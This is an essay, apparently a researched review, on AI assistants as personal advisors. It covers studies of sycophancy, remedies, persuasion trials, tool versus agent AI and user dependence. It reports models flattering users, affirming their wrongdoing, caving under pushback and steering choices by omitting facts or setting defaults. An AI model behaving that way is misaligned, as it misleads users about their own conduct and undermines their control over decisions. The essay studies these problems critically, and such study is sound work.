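| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 50% of participants who had received affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

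The participants nevertheless preferred the AI that affirmed them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, reported somewhat more trust in it, and were 13% more willing to return with similar questions. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest", perhaps partly because of its wording. According to a Stanford news article (2026), the models rarely told users they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. When one user asked about having pretended to their girlfriend to be unemployed for two years, the model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

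The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral reply, because readers often took neutral replies as approval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. In the live chats, some participants may have been right about their conflict, in which case more confidence would do them no harm. Apart from the letters, the study measured what people said they would do after a single conversation. The study is still strong evidence that an AI's approval changes how people judge their own behaviour, and that people don't rate the AI lower for this.

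### Anthropic's study of its own model

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in the requests for guidance described earlier, about 38,000 of its 639,000 conversations. It used a Claude model to assess whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion and spoke frankly. By this measure, Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Only 12% of the guidance conversations were about relationships, but at these rates they account for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

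Users pushed back on Claude in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with 15% on other subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't. Pushback should sometimes change an advisor's mind, since Dana may know something the assistant doesn't. But in relationship conversations, users sometimes added a lot of detail from their own side, which doesn't tell the assistant what the other person would say.

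Anthropic used these patterns to invent training scenarios for its next models. It then tested the models on real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It presented the earlier replies as the new model's own to make it harder for the model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance, and the rate also fell in other areas.

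Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the two models. It also graded its own product, using an automatic classifier from the same family of models, and its staff checked only a small subset of the results by hand. If Claude tends to miss a subtle kind of flattery when giving advice, it may also miss it when grading advice. The 9% isn't comparable with Cheng and colleagues' figures, since the two studies used different messages and definitions. The differences between subjects are more informative, although the grader could recognise sycophancy more easily in some subjects than in others.

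### Rewarding what people think later

If immediate approval is the problem, developers could ask people to rate advice after they have seen the results. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant using ratings from another language model. For one version, the model rated each conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer needed. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people.

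| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| People's rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Share who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants got nearly the same immediate ratings, though one led to nearly three times as much regret. This is direct evidence for the remedy, but it comes from small, older models and a task where the right answer was clear within minutes. Dana won't know for years whether the course was a good idea, and nobody can yet simulate those years reliably.

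In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension to collect later verdicts from real users. It prompts people to rate an AI's answer, then to rate it again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight participants gave 71 follow-up ratings. When their trust in an answer changed, it mostly fell. With so few participants, the study mainly shows that the method can work.

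Later judgments of the advice have faults too, because Dana's tastes may have changed and good luck can make bad advice look wise. It may be more useful to ask whether the assistant left out something she later wished she had known than whether she is glad she followed the advice.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction: lowering the score whenever the assistant agrees with a user who is wrong. They prove that, in their idealised setting, this is the smallest change that stops training from increasing sycophancy, but they haven't trained a model with it. The correction also requires knowing that the user is wrong, which is feasible for trivia, but nobody knows the right answer to Dana's question.

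### Representing the other side

Developers could also require an assistant to present the other person's side of a conflict. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This exploratory result suggests why flattery makes people less willing to apologise, but it doesn't show that adding that perspective would make them more willing.

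The assistant would do better to ask Dana what her sister would say happened, or to set out the sister's most plausible reasons in as much detail as Dana's, than to add "of course, your sister may see it differently" to every answer and go on taking Dana's side. Giving the other side a hearing doesn't mean treating both sides as equally right. For the woman whose boyfriend has hit her, a paragraph about his point of view would do more harm than good.

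When Dana is choosing between jobs, the assistant can argue the other side by making the best case for the one she is leaning against. Reading that case takes her a minute, and she can ignore it if it is unconvincing.

### Loyalty and commercial aims

Lawyers and some financial advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, which means putting the client's interests ahead of their own. The legal scholar Jack Balkin argued in "Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment" (2016) that online companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in "A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries" (2019) that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and can't be loyal to both shareholders and users if the company profits by acting against its users' interests.

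Such duties seem to have some effect in finance. In "Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice" (2019), Vivek Bhattacharya, Gastón Illanes and Manisha Padi compared American states that impose different duties on advisers who sell annuities, and found that a fiduciary duty raised clients' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. Returns can be measured, but a court would find it much harder to decide whether an assistant was disloyal when it told Dana that her motivation would carry her through. A workable duty for AI companies would therefore have to cover things a regulator can check, such as whether the company tests for sycophancy before release. Cheng and colleagues recommend audits of this kind because they doubt that market forces will solve the problem.

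The duty would also have to be to Dana's interests rather than to her side of every argument. A defence lawyer is loyal to a client by arguing the client's case. An assistant designed to be loyal in that way would be sycophantic when Dana described a quarrel with her sister.

Commercial aims can distort advice even when nobody sets out to flatter. If the college paid the AI company for every student who enrolled, Dana couldn't tell whether the assistant recommended the course because it suited her or because of the payment. Telling her about the payment might not help much. In "The Dirt on Coming Clean" (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisors who earned more if the estimates were too high. When the advisors had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the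 advice enough to make up for it. It would be safer to keep such payments from influencing the advice.

Even if commissions were banned, the company would still want Dana to come back. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that usage-based pricing and user-retention targets both reward continued conversation, even when less of it would be better for the person. A company that sells subscriptions also has reason to please subscribers. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the AI that affirmed them, so flattery could make money even without advertisers. A company could eventually lose customers if it became known for bad advice, but Dana would seldom find out that an answer had flattered her.

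Anderson and colleagues propose that companies offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being, and disclose each mode's aim. Users could choose this mode and ask for a coach who challenges them or a collaborator who thinks with them. The proposal has not been tested in a trial. Its weakness is that users have to opt in, and the people who most want agreement are probably the least likely to choose a coach.

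### When bluntness is bad advice

An assistant trained to avoid flattery might become harsh or contrary. It could tell Dana at two in the morning, after a terrible shift, that she has a record of giving up. Even if that estimate were sound, she would probably close the conversation without learning anything, and as with Tiberius's overcritical friend, she might not bring up the next problem. Disagreement can also be wrong. Humans affirmed the user in 39% of the ordinary requests for advice that Cheng and colleagues collected, so an assistant that never did would fail many people who had made sensible choices.

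But an assistant can give frank advice kindly. In the first of the *Science* experiments, using a warm tone instead of a neutral one made little difference to how right participants thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, whether the replies were flattering or disapproving. Anderson and colleagues similarly separate emotional support from endorsement, and want an assistant that disagrees to explain briefly why, using the person's own goals or the evidence.

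In an example from Anthropic, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user pushed back. Opus 4.7 reassured the user that the messages themselves weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The assistant could tell Dana that wanting to leave nursing after eighteen years makes sense, then give its 40% estimate and explain how she could improve her chances. If she replies with a fact it didn't know, it may need to change the estimate. It shouldn't change the estimate just because she says she is sure, but it can still help her enrol.

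## Leaving the decision with the person

Once Dana has heard a frank 40% estimate, she is free to enrol, stay in her job or ask somebody else. This freedom was the main reason for preferring an AI that only advises. But she could have every right to refuse its advice and still be unable to exercise that right.

### The right to refuse and the ability to use it

Dana has formal control of the decision if nothing happens until she agrees. An assistant can guarantee this just by waiting for her answer. She has real control only if she can also judge the advice, turn it down without losing much, and find out what else she could do.

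She could lack any of these while keeping the formal right to decide. If she has never heard that 40% of students drop out, she can't judge a recommendation to enrol. If the hospital provides the assistant and her manager can read the conversations, she can refuse advice to stay on the late shifts, but her manager will see that she is thinking of leaving. And if the assistant discusses only the course and the late shifts, she can reject both without learning that the day ward has a vacancy.

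The philosopher Joseph Raz made a similar point about autonomy in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), using the example of a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on but no way out. The man can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his left ear, but Raz thought his life wasn't autonomous because none of his choices matter. Raz thought autonomy required suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. An assistant that accepts every refusal doesn't coerce Dana, but it could still manipulate her or leave out her best option.

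Real control comes in degrees, and some decisions need more of it than others. Dana can phone the college just because the assistant suggests it, since an unnecessary call would waste only five minutes. She needs to understand the reasons much better before she gives up her job.

### Steering a choice that nobody has taken away

The way the assistant frames and orders the facts can change what Dana wants, even when it isn't trying to influence her. Its choice of which facts to mention can have a larger effect, and there may be no false statement to alert her to it.

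Suppose six facts bear on whether the course is right for her, three in favour and three against. Each fact in favour doubles the odds she gives to its being right, and each fact against halves them. If she starts at even odds, hearing all six leaves her there. If the assistant mentions all three facts in favour but only one against, her odds become

$$1 \times 2^3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 4$$

or 4 to 1, which is 80%. The answer included an objection, so it seemed balanced, and Dana could check all four facts and find them true. To notice the problem, she would have to know about the two that are missing. Asking "what is the best reason not to do this?" would help, but only if the assistant answers fully.

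Defaults can steer people without giving them new information. In "The Power of Suggestion" (2001), the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically. Employees could opt out, just as they could opt in before, but far more of them joined, and many kept the contribution rate and fund the company had picked.

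An assistant could do the same to Dana by drafting her application and telling her it will go out on Friday unless she cancels it first. If she works four late shifts that week and never gets round to thinking about it, she will have applied.

Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026), in *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, argue that influence of this kind is harder to spot than the "dark patterns" on websites, such as a hidden cancel button, because it comes through default settings, automated suggestions and ordinary conversation. They propose adding friction, small deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. The proposal is a starting point for discussion and has not been tested in a trial. Friction everywhere would only annoy people, so it would make most sense just before Dana pays the fee or resigns.

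No default is completely neutral. If the assistant does nothing until Dana decides, she stays in her job and loses her place if the deadline passes. Waiting is still easier to defend than the Friday default, provided the assistant reminds her of the deadline, because it doesn't commit her to anything she hasn't chosen.

### How readily people follow an assistant's advice

Steering would matter less if people usually ignored what assistants told them. The best evidence on this comes from a randomised trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports the trial, which had 2,302 participants, broadly representative of the UK population.

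In July 2025, participants chose to discuss health, careers or relationships and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine conditions for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Eight conditions covered every combination of three choices: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether the instructions called for specific actions or general advice, and whether the model received the participant's personal details and answers. In the ninth, the control, participants talked about a hobby or interest instead. About 95% returned two to three weeks later to report what they had done.

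Of those who received personal advice, 75.6% said they followed it, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. Neither emphasizing safety nor requesting specific actions reliably changed it.

The personal information may have made the advice fit better, or only made it seem to fit better. Participants whose assistant had this information also reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up than those whose assistant didn't, which gives some support to the first explanation. But the assistant had only one set of questionnaire answers, and Luettgau and colleagues suspect that one that remembers many conversations could have a larger effect.

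The researchers also had an AI model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation on how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Participants weren't reliably less likely to follow higher-stakes advice, and more than 60% followed advice with high or very high stakes. Luettgau and colleagues' conclusion that people don't adjust their reliance on AI to the stakes is a little too strong, because their estimate suggested that people followed advice less often at higher stakes, and its 95% interval, from −0.17 to 0.01, only just included zero. Most participants also raised fairly low-stakes issues.

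Following high-stakes advice can also be the right choice. Someone with chest pain who is told to go to hospital immediately should go. But people should check advice more carefully when the stakes are higher, and the trial offers only indirect evidence on how carefully they check. Participants who asked more questions and raised more objections were not reliably more or less likely to follow the advice. If their questions had exposed a lot of bad advice, they would probably have followed it less often.

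People were more likely to follow advice they found surprising. This could be good news, because an advisor is most useful when it tells people something they didn't know, as Lonnie-Plus would have done about the milk. But people also tend to be least able to judge advice they didn't expect. The researchers didn't vary how surprising the advice was, so the trial can't show whether surprise made people follow it.

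Following the advice didn't make people measurably better off than chatting about a hobby. The personal-advice group's change right after the conversation was 0.09 lower than the hobby group's on a combined score from ten measures of mood, health and well-being. Talking about a problem may have lowered people's spirits, or talking about a hobby may have raised them, and the paper describes the result both ways. By the follow-up, the two groups no longer differed reliably.

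The 75.6% figure relies on people's own reports, and some may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Someone whose assistant recommended more exercise could count one walk as following the advice. The trial also didn't establish what people would have done anyway, so the figure isn't the share of people whose decisions the AI changed. The comparison with hobbies doesn't resolve this, since people may have more reason to act on a health problem than on a suggestion about board games. No group received advice from a human, so we can't tell whether people defer to AI more than they would to a friend.

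The trial also tested one conversation with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and an extra filter blocked potentially harmful replies. Newer assistants may give better advice or be more convincing. Still, the trial makes it hard to argue that an AI has little influence because it only advises.

### How persuasive an AI can be

In the UK trial, the model was instructed to help people with their problems. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI instructed to change people's minds. They ran four experiments, most of them on British policy questions, with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human assigned to persuade them, and rated it again.

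The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them in advance. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models beat them by another 4.6 points. When 43 of the debaters came back after about eight hours of practice and coaching with the AI, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

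The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as little and as slowly as the debaters. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The limit cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across human and AI persuader groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims participants read had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

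This suggests that giving people more information doesn't always protect their control over a decision. Dana can check three facts about the course in an evening, but she can't check 37, and a long answer may convince her just because it is long. The assistant would do better to give her the few facts that matter most to the decision and let her ask for more.

An experiment on policy opinions may be a poor guide to decisions about one's own life, where people know more and care more. The participants also didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Another of the experiments did measure real behaviour, but at very low stakes. People could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

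In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about political opinions, which people can revise before an election. It would be less reassuring for Dana, who might resign before the effect faded.

### Telling counsel from steering

Changing someone's mind isn't wrong in itself, and an advisor that never did it would be useless. A common way to distinguish manipulation from good counsel is that a manipulator intends to trick people. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that this works for a fraudster using AI but not for an AI that steers people without anyone intending it to.

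Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a test that ignores intentions. It asks what the person would approve of under "semi-ideal conditions", where they have seen all the available information relevant to the choice and have had enough time to think. Roughly:

A statement is manipulative if it tends to lead a person to choose an option that they would judge, under semi-ideal conditions, to be worse for their actual circumstances than what they would have chosen without it.

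Tarsney took the idea from ideal advisor theories. An earlier version of his test followed the example model, but he dropped it because of the conditional fallacy.

Tarsney's conditions are much less demanding than Railton's. The person doesn't have to know everything, reason well or even draw the right conclusions from what they have seen. Researchers could therefore put real people in roughly these conditions and find out what they choose. Tarsney also doesn't want developers to decide what is good for people. If the test were about people's true interests, a developer could use it to justify an AI that exaggerates the benefits of exercise.

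The test handles many of Dana's cases well. Suppose the assistant leaves out two objections and she enrols, but with all six facts and a week off she would have thought it better to stay. The assistant has manipulated her, although everything it told her was true. If a blunt 40% estimate puts her off enrolling and she would still agree with that decision after a week's thought, the assistant has counselled her, however much the estimate upset her.

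But the test depends only on which option the person ends up choosing. Suppose the assistant brings up the course every night until Dana gives in, and she would have endorsed enrolling anyway. The assistant passes because it hasn't led her to a worse option. Under Tarsney's separate test for deception, a statement is deceptive if it moves someone's beliefs away from those they would endorse under the same conditions. An inflated estimate of Dana's chances would fail that test, but nagging needn't change her beliefs at all. She could still reasonably complain that the assistant had worn her down, even if she was glad to be on the course.

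Other accounts are based on how the influence works. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) holds that deception always does some harm of this kind because it bypasses a person's rational decision-making. In reply to a similar proposal, Tarsney argues that people also skip deliberation when they take a trustworthy advisor's word, and that this may lead them to wise choices. He is right that skipping deliberation isn't always bad. But when Dana accepts the assistant's word about a pension deadline, she has decided to rely on it, which she did not do with the nagging.

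The test has a second gap, which matters more for Dana. If Carlsmith is right that well-informed versions of a person can disagree without either being mistaken, Dana might not see either the course or her job as worse under semi-ideal conditions. The assistant could then steer her towards either one and still pass the test, so the test protects her least when the facts leave most of the decision up to her.

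To cover these cases, one could also ask whether the influence would survive if Dana knew how it worked. If the assistant described the course last because people tend to favour the last thing they read, telling her so would probably weaken the effect. Telling her that it gave the completion rate because the rate matters would change nothing. This question also misses some cases, since, as Tarsney observes, advertisements can manipulate people who know they are looking at advertisements.

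Even in the cases that Tarsney's test handles well, researchers would have to compare what people choose without the AI, after talking to it, and under semi-ideal conditions, for many people and many kinds of choice. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of work for a single model. He therefore suggests training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add missing context, and requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model, the prompt and the full original output. Such a record could show Dana that a company had instructed the assistant to promote a particular college, but it wouldn't reveal a bias that the model had picked up in training.

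### Advisors that also carry out tasks

In 2012, before today's assistants existed, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI would be safer if it only gave information. He made the argument in an essay criticising the Singularity Institute, which worked on risks from advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts the part that distinguishes "tool" AI from "agent" AI.

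Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who doesn't like it can ask for another. In his description, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would best achieve some goal. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent carries out the action. He saw no reason to expect the tool to trick the user, because nothing in its instructions rewards getting the user to act.

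That depends on how the tool produces its summary. A commenter in *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”* considered a program that looks for the report most likely to rid a patient of a disease. It might choose one so terrifying that the patient kills himself, since the disease would then be gone. The commenter thought a real tool would avoid this by working out the answer separately from how to present it, so that it doesn't choose its words for their effect on the reader.

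Today's assistants don't clearly meet that condition, even when they only talk. They are trained on people's ratings, and raters judge an answer's wording along with its content. This training doesn't give the assistant a plan for Dana's career, but it does shape what she reads according to how people react to it. Google Maps's output isn't shaped this way if it simply displays the highest-scoring route.

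Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would not stay tools for long. His first argument is that if a human's approval accounts for half the delay in a trading system, competitors will remove the human, because no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. In chess tournaments where people played with computer help, the humans at first added a lot by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking the wrong square. He adds that people who ask for directions really want to be at their destination.

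Second, he argues that agents will be more intelligent, because acting lets them choose which data to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to think about a problem. An agent can always restrict itself to giving advice, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. *Tools want to become agents* adds that if someone asks a very capable tool for the best plan, that plan may involve letting the AI carry it out.

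Developers have largely built agents, as Gwern expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that warns of the dangers of advanced AI, explains that building agents makes business sense because users want them. An assistant that advises Dana about the course may also be able to fill in the application, email the college and put the exam dates in her calendar.

Gwern's economic argument is weaker for decisions like Dana's, because no competitor gains an advantage if she takes a week to think. In chess, the goal is fixed and the human contributes only better or worse moves. But when Dana weighs security against interesting work, her judgment may partly determine which option is right for her, so removing her from the process would remove part of the standard for judging the result. She might still be happy to let an assistant handle the forms.

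But an assistant's ability to fill in the forms can affect the decision. Suppose it can complete the course application in a minute, while a move to the day ward requires an awkward conversation that only Dana can have with her manager. The course is now the easier option for a reason unrelated to its merits. To offset this, the assistant could help her prepare for the conversation before it offers to apply. It should also leave steps that are hard to undo, such as resigning, to her.

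Asking for confirmation before each action is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because, as Gwern notes, people check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. If Dana has approved forty small requests this week, her tap on the forty-first doesn't show that she read it. People do seem warier of AI that acts. In Park and colleagues' experiment, participants refused all the advisors more often when the advisor would act for them, but they had no time to form a habit of approving requests.

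### When human advisers expect a second opinion from AI

Dana could protect herself by also asking someone else, such as a careers adviser at the college. This works best if the two opinions are independent. But the adviser may guess that she will also ask an AI, type the same question into one, and adjust his advice after seeing the answer.

Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, model the consequences mathematically. A person starts with an estimate of some quantity, hears an adviser's figure, and may also consult an AI. She then averages the figures she has, giving more weight to the sources she trusts more. The adviser knows what figure the AI would give but not whether she will consult it, and he picks the figure he expects to bring her final estimate closest to his target.

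Suppose Dana wants to know the starting salary after the course. She guesses $60,000, and the adviser privately agrees, but he knows the AI will say $70,000. If she trusts her own guess and both sources equally, her final estimate after asking everyone is

$$\frac{60{,}000 + \text{adviser's figure} + 70{,}000}{3}$$

If the adviser is sure she will ask the AI, he tells her $50,000, which brings the average back to $60,000. If he is unsure, he gives a figure between the two.

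| Chance the adviser gives to her asking the AI | Figure he tells her | Her estimate if she doesn't ask | Her estimate if she asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60,000 | $60,000 | $63,300 |
| 50% | $56,900 | $58,500 | $62,300 |
| 100% | $50,000 | $55,000 | $60,000 |

Even this well-meaning adviser has told her something he doesn't believe. If he was certain she would ask and she doesn't, her figure ends up $5,000 too low. If she does ask, she gets the right figure but may conclude that the experts differ by $20,000 when they really differ by $10,000.

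The model is more worrying if the adviser's target isn't the truth. Liu and Sinchaisri measure the adviser's loss by how far the person's estimate ends up from his target, whatever that target is. If the person is certain to consult an AI and the adviser can predict its answer, he can offset that answer completely and his loss is zero. So a second opinion that everyone expects may give the person no protection. But the adviser can offset only the part of the AI's answer that he can predict.

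Real advisers can't adjust their advice as freely as the advisers in the model. Suppose a recruiter wants Dana to believe $75,000, while she and the AI both say $60,000. To raise the average of the three figures to $75,000, he would have to claim $105,000, and she would probably stop believing him. The person in the model never becomes suspicious like this. Liu and Sinchaisri do consider advisers who are penalized for departing from a benchmark figure, and those advisers adjust their advice less.

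Offsetting can also help people when the AI is wrong and the adviser is right. Liu and Sinchaisri ran an online experiment in which 69 people played a city manager and made forecasts, such as how many applications a grant programme would receive. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, including the advice labelled as AI. When the main adviser's figures were shifted in the opposite direction to the personal AI's error, the average final forecast was more accurate than with unadjusted advice, though errors remained. Participants who had advice from both AI sources gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. Some didn't bother to get the personal AI's advice when they had to type in a code for it.

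A second opinion is therefore still worth having, but it matters how Dana gets it. A second AI may add little if developers trained it on much the same text, because the two could share a mistake. Before asking the careers adviser, she could write down her own estimate, and she could avoid mentioning whether she has asked an AI. She could also ask him how many of last year's graduates found jobs, and where, since a list of employers would be harder for him to slant than a single salary figure.

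## Recognising and limiting dependence

Seeing a careers adviser takes Dana an afternoon, while the assistant answers in seconds. After a few years of good answers, she may stop asking anyone else, and later stop forming her own view before she asks. Dependence is reliance that leaves a person less able or less willing to judge without the advisor. Frequent use isn't a problem in itself, but dependence is, because the case for an AI that only advises assumes that Dana judges the advice.

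### How dependence weakens the case for advising

Dependence usually begins with less checking. In the first year, Dana phones the college to confirm what the assistant told her about the fees. The assistant is right about this and most other things, so by the third year she no longer phones anyone. This is sensible up to a point, but checking was also how she would have found out that a recommendation didn't suit her, and the reply to the misfit objection relied on her noticing a bad fit and saying so.

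Someone who relies on an assistant for hard choices may become worse at making them alone. After three years without practice, for example, she may be slower and less sure of herself. If she checks a recommendation, she may miss errors she would once have caught.

Eventually, the assistant may shape the values Dana uses to judge its advice. Suppose that whenever she mentions security, it asks what she is afraid of. The question is reasonable to ask once, but after several hundred conversations she has come to think of her wish for security as a kind of cowardice. When the assistant recommends leaving nursing, she agrees wholeheartedly. The alienation objection no longer seems to apply, because she cares about what the assistant recommends. But she cares partly because the assistant has been recommending it for years.

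This creates a circularity problem. Advisors and developers want to rely on reflective endorsement, the approval a person would still give after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Dana may be glad of the advice five years later, but her approval is good evidence that the advice was good only if she would probably have disapproved of bad advice.

Suppose the advice was equally likely to be good or bad, and that Dana would later endorse good advice 90% of the time and bad advice 30% of the time. If she endorses it, the odds that it was good are

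$$\frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3$$

or 75%. Now suppose the assistant has shaped her values so much that she would endorse bad advice 80% of the time. The odds fall to 0.9/0.8, which is about 53%. She is just as pleased as before, but her approval now tells us almost nothing.

An advisor's influence on a person's values becomes a serious problem when the same advisor also supplies much of the advice that the person uses those values to judge. Family, books and jobs shape people's values too, and we don't conclude that adults can't judge their own lives. But these influences usually pull in different directions, and few come from the source whose advice the person is judging.

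### What less checking costs

The cost of checking less is easiest to see with questions that have right answers. If an advisor is wrong in a share $e$ of cases and the user catches a share $c$ of its errors, she is misled in

$$e \times (1 - c)$$

of cases. The table gives invented figures for a careful user, who catches half the errors, and a dependent user, who catches a tenth of them.

| | Advisor wrong in 10% of cases | Advisor wrong in 40% of cases |
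|---|---|---|
| Careful user is misled | 5% | 20% |
| Dependent user is misled | 9% | 36% |
| Careful user notices an error | 5% | 20% |
| Dependent user notices an error | 1% | 4% |

While the advisor is good, the dependent user is misled in only four more cases out of a hundred than the careful one, and she saves a lot of effort. If the advisor's error rate rises to 40%, the difference grows to sixteen cases. The rate could rise because the company changes the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in April 2025, or because the user starts asking harder questions. For example, she might come to trust the assistant on pension dates and then ask it whether to marry.

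The dependent user would probably be slow to realise that the advice had got worse. The bad advisor is wrong 40% of the time, but she notices only 4 errors in a hundred pieces of advice, so it looks 96% reliable to her. The careful user noticed 5 in a hundred even when the advisor was good.

Declining judgment makes it harder to go back to deciding without an assistant. Suppose Dana was originally wrong in 15% of cases when she decided alone. Following a good advisor with hardly any checking misled her in 9%, so relying on it made sense. When the advisor gets worse, she ought to go back to deciding alone. But if her own error rate has meanwhile risen to 30%, she will be wrong twice as often as before she had an assistant.

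The calculation assumes that users never reject good advice, which favours careful users. It also doesn't cover changes in values, because it treats an error as something the user could in principle recognise.

### Signs of lost judgment in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for people handing over their judgment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Their definition of disempowerment resembles the steps above. A person is disempowered to the extent that

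1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments are not true to her own values, or
3. her actions don't fit her values.

A transcript seldom shows a person's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could lead to it. They compare this potential with the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness. Even an excellent doctor has the potential to do harm, and whether harm follows depends on whether the doctor does what the patient would consider in their own interest.

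A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain did the research, gives the rates of "severe" ratings in its summary of the study.

| Potential for | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgments | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |
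| Distorted actions | The user leaves many decisions to it, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Moderate or severe potential was most common in conversations about personal subjects. It appeared in roughly 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. The severe rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues point out that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

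In one common pattern, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the message almost unchanged, and came back for the next one. Some users who relied heavily on Claude asked it whether to shower or eat first. According to Anthropic, Claude seldom pushed people into relying on it this way, and instead went along when they asked.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs up than the average. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted on value judgments or scripts that weren't really theirs. This last result is partly true by definition, because the researchers identified these cases largely by looking for expressions of regret. It therefore offers only limited reassurance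 that people recognise the harm later.

The users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, and most of them kept those beliefs. The conversation had already changed what they believed when they approved of it, which is the circularity problem applied to beliefs instead of values. The December sample contained no detectable case of a user adopting values that weren't her own. But a person whose values had really changed would have nothing to regret, so a method that depends on regret could hardly detect such a case.

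The study has other limits. It examined conversations one at a time, so it can't show whether anyone became more dependent. It covered one company's assistant, and that company's own model, Claude, did the rating. Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of validation cases, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

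Advice with potential for disempowerment can also be good advice. One of the study's examples of distorted value judgments is an assistant that calls partners "abusive" and tells users they must leave. That would be good advice for the woman whose boyfriend has hit her twice. Sharma and colleagues agree that safety should come first in a crisis, but a rating based on how much someone defers can't distinguish her conversation from one where the assistant condemned an innocent boyfriend.

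Among conversations that users rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. The people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles.

### People who ask for verdicts

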